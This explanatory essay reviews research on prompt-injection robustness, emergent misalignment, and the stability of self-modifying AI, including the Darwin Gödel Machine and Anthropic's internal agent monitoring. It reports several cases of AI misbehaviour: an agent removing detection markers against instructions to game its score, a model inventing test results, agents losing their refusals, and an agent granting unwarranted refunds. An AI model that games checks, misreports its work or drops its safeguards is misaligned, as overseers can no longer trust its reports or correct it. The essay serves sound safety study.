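Newer commercial models aren't always more robust than the ones they replace. One common attack on AI agents is prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% on OpenAI's own test and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 96.3%. The failure rate therefore rose more than 18-fold, though thezvi thinks a score of 99.8% means the test was unrealistically easy. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on an outside company's prompt-injection benchmark.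 On Anthropic's wider set of attacks, however, it was about as vulnerable as Anthropic's two previous top models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can change a model's character without anyone intending it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

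Researchers disagree about whether this effect grows with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed neutral sentences. They did this twice per model and counted an effect as consistent if it appeared both times. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 different datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so a model that goes from 10% to 28% has risen 18 points out of a possible 90 and scores 0.2.

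The fairest test of size is to compare models within a family:

| Family | Study | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Domingues and colleagues | 8 billion: 0.236 | 32 billion: 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 | Domingues and colleagues | 4 billion: 0.217 | 12 billion: 0.220 |
| Qwen3 | Schreiber and Goldstein | 4 billion: no effect | 235 billion: consistent effect |
| Llama 3.1 | Schreiber and Goldstein | 8 billion: no effect | 70 billion: effect in one run of two |
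| GPT-OSS | Schreiber and Goldstein | 20 billion: no effect | 120 billion: no effect |

The two studies may not conflict, because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only above 200 billion. But the evidence about smaller models conflicts too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which training on bad medical advice misaligned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in about 42% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter one in at most 9%, the reverse of the order in the table. Which size looks more fragile may therefore depend on the training data.

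Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect across model families. The correlation depends largely on a few very large models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Training also made a large difference at a fixed size. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters with or without post-training, but the post-trained version shifted by 3.74 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.82 for the base version. Models that were better aligned at the start generally declined more.

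Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation across model families between a model's size and how much it changed. Ministral 3, which has 14 billion parameters, changed most and scored 0.565, while Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 0.079. Ministral lost general ability during the training, which may have inflated its score. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion, barely changed, perhaps because the training method affected only part of its unusual design.

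*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), which studied a different kind of training, gives the clearest sign that greater capability could reduce stability. It trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each repeatedly on its own output, with the word "Excellent" as an added cue. The larger the model, the more its compliance with harmful requests rose. The paper attributes this to larger models responding more strongly to their context, which this kind of training exploits. If so, the ability that helps a model follow instructions also makes it easier to misalign.

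However, smaller models started out more compliant, so they had less room to get worse. If a small model's compliance goes from 60% to 70% and a large one's goes from 10% to 32.5%, the large model's compliance rises by more than twice as many points, but both models score 0.25 on the measure that Domingues and colleagues use. The difference in starting compliance can't explain the whole trend, because the smallest model became less compliant, but it could exaggerate the trend.

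How long developers train a model may matter more than its size. Schreiber and Goldstein found seven cases in which a model trained on insecure code became misaligned. In five of them, stopping training earlier would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Early stopping worked less well for models trained on bad medical advice, which is closer to the harms they were testing for. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that both the misalignment and its reversal depended on minor features of the training data, so some of the reported differences between models may come from the data.

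### One family at many sizes

None of these studies tests models of many sizes, with identical post-training, under all of these pressures. Such a study would show whether models of one size are steadier in general or only under a particular kind of pressure. It should repeat the comparison with at least two post-training recipes, since the results for Gemma and DeepSeek-V3.1 show how much post-training can change the outcome.

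Two model sizes per family are too few to show whether size affects steadiness. If size had no effect, the larger model would still look steadier about half the time. With six sizes, steadiness would increase at every step up in size by chance only once in 720 times. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because Llama 3.1 became misaligned in one run and not in the other. They should keep testing after removing each pressure to measure how well the models recover.

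## Whether an AI that modifies itself would stay stable

An AI that rewrites its own code, memory or training has to judge its changes with the same mind it is changing. A minor lapse in judgment could matter a great deal over thousands of changes.

### Flaws and repairs

A simple model helps to show how this could go, though it is only an illustration and its numbers do not describe any real system. Each change introduces a flaw with probability *p*, and the AI repairs a fraction *r* of these flaws. Any flaw it misses is permanent. The chance that it has no flaw after *n* changes is then

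(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.02, the results are:

| Share of flaws repaired | Number of changes | Average flaws left | Chance of no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 95% | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Better repair makes a large difference over 100 changes, but an AI that makes ten times as many changes loses the whole benefit. A more capable AI would probably repair more of its flaws, but it would probably also make more changes, because it would think of more improvements and carry them out faster. Whether it would be more stable depends on whether the share of flaws it misses falls faster than the number of changes rises. To stay equally stable while making ten times as many changes, it would have to cut that share to a tenth.

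The model allows the AI only one chance to repair each flaw, which is too pessimistic. Suppose the AI keeps looking for old flaws and has a 10% chance of fixing each one every time it makes a change. The average number of flaws then levels off at 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, and the AI has about an 82% chance of being free of flaws at any moment.

Flaws in an AI's goals are an exception. The AI judges changes by its current goals, so if those have shifted, it won't see anything to repair. If agents protect their goals, as Omohundro argues, the AI would then protect the wrong ones.

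### Flaws that are not independent

The model also treats flaws as independent, like separate coin tosses. But if the same AI checks every change, it will probably keep missing the same kinds of flaw.

Suppose there are two groups of AIs, and each AI makes 1,000 changes, again with *p* at 0.02. In the first group, every AI has a 95% chance of catching each flaw. In the second, 95% of the AIs catch every flaw and the other 5% catch none. Both groups average one flaw per AI, but 37% of the first group have no flaws, compared with 95% of the second. The remaining 5% of the second group have about 20 flaws each. Shared blind spots can therefore make failure rarer but much worse.

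A flaw can also damage an AI's ability to repair itself. If the first flaw it misses cuts the share of flaws it repairs from 95% to 50%, it will go from gaining one lasting flaw per 1,000 changes to one per 100.

### Trusting a successor

An AI could try to avoid all flaws by making only changes it can prove are safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a forum post, announced a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on a problem with this approach. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the same design repeats like the tiles on a floor.

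Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a fixed set of logical rules that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rules. It can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is useful for thinking of actions that the original agent can't foresee. So the agent needs to prove in general that any action that can be proved safe from the rules really is safe.

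Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. Under the theorem, any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if the rules prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. For example, let X be "0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, "if the rules prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that the rules never prove 0 = 1, and so are consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that such rules can't prove their own consistency.

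An agent can use stronger rules to prove that weaker ones are reliable, so it could approve a successor that uses weaker rules. But that successor could only approve one with still weaker rules, and each generation would be able to prove less than the last. The agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This is a more serious problem than the lack of proofs for some safe changes, because an agent could reject a few good ideas without much harm.

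Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, an observation they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They sketch basic conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Such an agent doesn't need to be certain that its successor is safe. If a safe successor would gain 10 units and an unsafe one would lose 1,000, the agent should build the successor as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%.

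But small risks add up, as they do in the flaw-and-repair model. With a 0.1% risk per generation, the chance of getting through 1,000 generations safely is 37%. A forum discussion of the problem uses the example of a person whose brain has been copied into a computer and who edits the copy a billion times. To have a 90% chance of avoiding any serious mistake, they would need to keep the risk per edit below about one in ten billion. One participant argued that only formally verified proofs could justify that much confidence, and that a careful person without them would make far fewer edits.

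### Testing changes instead of proving them safe

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and tested the rewrites instead.

The system starts with one programming agent, which runs on an existing language model and has two simple tools. The agent reads the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. The system then picks an agent from the archive to modify next, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.

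After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on one benchmark, SWE-bench, up from 20%, and 30.7% on another, Polyglot, up from 14.2%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model, so they were not just adaptations to one model's quirks.

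The archive let the system recover from a bad change by going back to an earlier agent. It also let the system keep building on a weak agent that later turned out to be useful. Two of the steps that led to the best agent on SWE-bench had temporarily lowered the score. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. The agents had no control over the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify, so a flaw in an agent could not damage either.

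A second experiment was less reassuring. The language model sometimes produced false reports of running a program's tests, with invented results, so Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They detected the problem by adding special markers to the records of real tool use and checking whether the model copied them into its own text. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers, against instructions, without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

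The cheating shows another way that flaws can lack independence. An ordinary flaw may pass a test by luck, but a flaw that raises the score makes the system more likely to choose the agent that has it for further modification. The test then spreads the flaw instead of removing it. A more capable AI might be better at finding both real improvements and loopholes in the test.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their main experiments, but the programming benchmarks did not test whether the agents kept other good qualities. They suggest that future systems could include a part that can stop the rest and that the AI can't modify. Some developers have done the opposite, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes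 another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all an agent's descendants. That could help with changes whose benefits appear late, but it would not prevent cheating if the descendants inherit the same loophole.

### Learning without forgetting

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the code around its language model but not the model itself. An AI that also retrains itself faces the *stability–plasticity dilemma*. A network that learns new things easily also tends to lose old ones, and protecting its earlier learning can stop it from learning more.

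A network with only two weights, or adjustable numbers, is enough to show the problem. For inputs *a* and *b*, its output is

*w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b*.

Both weights start at 1, so the network correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. Its developers then train it to answer 3 when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Only *w*<sub>1</sub> affects this answer, so training raises *w*<sub>1</sub> to 3. The network now answers 4 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1. If the developers had frozen *w*<sub>1</sub> to protect the old answer, the network could not have learned the new one.

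The two tasks don't conflict, because weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer to both. But training on the new task alone never changes *w*<sub>2</sub>, so it can't find this solution. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. A larger network has more ways to fit both tasks, so greater capability might ease the dilemma, but only if the training includes a reason to preserve the old skill. An AI that sets its own exercises may overlook the need for one.

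### Self-improvement and safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended harm in agents that improve themselves by retraining their models, storing memories, making tools or reorganising how they work.

Some models in the retraining experiments invented programming problems and learned by solving them. All of these models became less safe, even though the training data they made contained no explicitly harmful material. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing websites. The two-weight network similarly lost an old answer while learning something that did not contradict it.

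Memory could cause harm without any retraining. A programming agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software work, then consulted them when asked for harmful code. Its refusal rate dropped from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another test, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then gave a customer an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed at about round 60. Safety had declined gradually in the models that retrained themselves, so a slow trend may give some warning in those models but none in agents that use memory.

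Shao and colleagues also tried to undo some of the damage. They instructed the memory agent to treat memories as references and not as rules, and they instructed a group of agents that had reorganised its work to consider safety when choosing between solutions. The last column of the table shows how much of the damage these instructions reversed, calculated in the same way as recovery in the pacing animals example.

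| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the instruction | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Organisation of work | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Organisation of work | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

These figures are well below the 95% repair rate in the illustration, but they measure the effect of instructions written by people, not how well an AI would repair itself. A more thorough remedy might also work better. A short instruction was more effective in a test of whether agents would adopt software containing hidden malicious code, where telling a large Qwen3 model to check for danger first raised its refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%. Like the models that corrected themselves when Tsui added the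 word "Wait", this one could do much more checking than it did by default.

The study provides little evidence about whether capability helps. When the researchers gave seven strong models a set of misleading memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely most often and GPT-5 least often, although both were among the most capable models of their time. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it would. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

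### Deep change and values

Tests can compare a system's behaviour before and after a change, but it may be unclear what counts as the same goal. In a dispute on AI safety forums, one side argues that a highly capable mind gains knowledge partly by changing its basic concepts and ways of thinking. On this view, the mind's strongest aims would act on every part of it, so no part would last long unless something actively preserved it. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting humans might come to believe that some artificial minds count as human. It would then protect those minds too, though the wording of its goal had not changed. This could happen through learning, even if the AI never edited its own code.

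Critics reply that even an extremely capable mind would seldom find it worthwhile to rebuild itself completely. Another reply is that people could keep control of how an AI updates its goals, though this assumes that the AI continues to accept that control. One critic found the argument too unclear to analyse, particularly the step from deep change to strong forces acting on everything.

A change in basic concepts doesn't always change what someone wants. For example, a person who learns that a table is mostly empty space still eats dinner at it. The argument gives a good reason to ask what would preserve an AI's values, but it doesn't show that preserving them is impossible. Like Bostrom's "dynamical constraints", it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can last.

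### Improvement without self-modification

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that rapid improvement doesn't require an AI that modifies itself. If AI systems take over more of the ordinary tasks that make up AI research, many separate systems can speed up AI development without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler expects strongly self-modifying agents to lose their practical value even as they become easier to build, because other systems would already provide the same abilities.

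This arrangement would help with the successor problem, because an old system would not have to approve its own replacement. Engineers could use one system to design a model, another to test it and a third to look for faults. But flaws could still build up, because a programming tool with a subtle fault might help to write the next tool, and systems built from the same underlying model might all miss the fault. Drexler's proposal allows independent checks, but developers would still have to carry them out.

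AI companies currently work in roughly the way Drexler describes. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development AI performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's claim that its model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check them.

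The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits how fast Anthropic can use the code Claude writes. If writing code once took 80% of the time and reviewing it 20%, making the writing ten times faster would speed up the whole process only about 3.6 times, since 1 / (0.08 + 0.2) ≈ 3.6. Even instant writing would make it only five times faster. A company facing this limit can slow down, review less carefully or hand more of the review to AI. In the flaw-and-repair model, reviewing less carefully lowers *r* while *n* is rising. AI reviewers could miss the same flaws as the AI that wrote the code.

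Anthropic already relies heavily on automated checks. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that a monitor examined every action before it took effect. Of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, the monitor blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. These figures don't give the repair rate, because nobody knows how many harmful actions the monitor missed. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them.

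Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data to verify its safety practices. The evaluators would be even more useful if they could measure how many flaws get past those practices.

### Measuring flaws and repairs directly

Researchers could estimate both parts of the flaw-and-repair model by letting AI models modify themselves in a sealed environment. They would need models of several sizes from one family, all with the same post-training. Each model would change its own tools, memory and weights over hundreds of rounds, while the researchers secretly planted flaws, such as a false memory or a deleted safety rule. The share of planted flaws that the model fixed would give an estimate of *r*. To find the flaws the model introduced, the researchers would regularly test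 a copy of it for all five kinds of stability. The model must never see these tests or their scores, or it might learn to cheat on them, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

Each run should have at least two versions, one in which the model checks its own changes and one in which a copy saved before the first change checks them. If the saved copy caught many more flaws, this would suggest that self-modification had damaged the model's ability to check itself. A third version could use a checker from a different model family to find flaws that the model and its earlier copy both miss.

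Repeating each run many times would show whether flaws are independent. If they are, the variance in flaws per run should be close to the average number of flaws. The two groups of AIs in the earlier example both averaged one flaw, but the variance would be about 1 in the first group and about 20 in the second. With only a few runs, researchers could easily miss the rare disasters and conclude that the second group was almost perfectly safe.

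The researchers should also report flaws both per change and per week. If *p* is 0.02, a small model that makes 100 changes a week and misses 20% of its flaws will gain an average of 0.4 lasting flaws a week. A larger model that makes 1,000 changes a week and misses only 4% will gain 0.8. The larger model gains one-fifth as many lasting flaws per change but twice as many per week. If its developers limited it to 100 changes a week, it would gain only 0.08.
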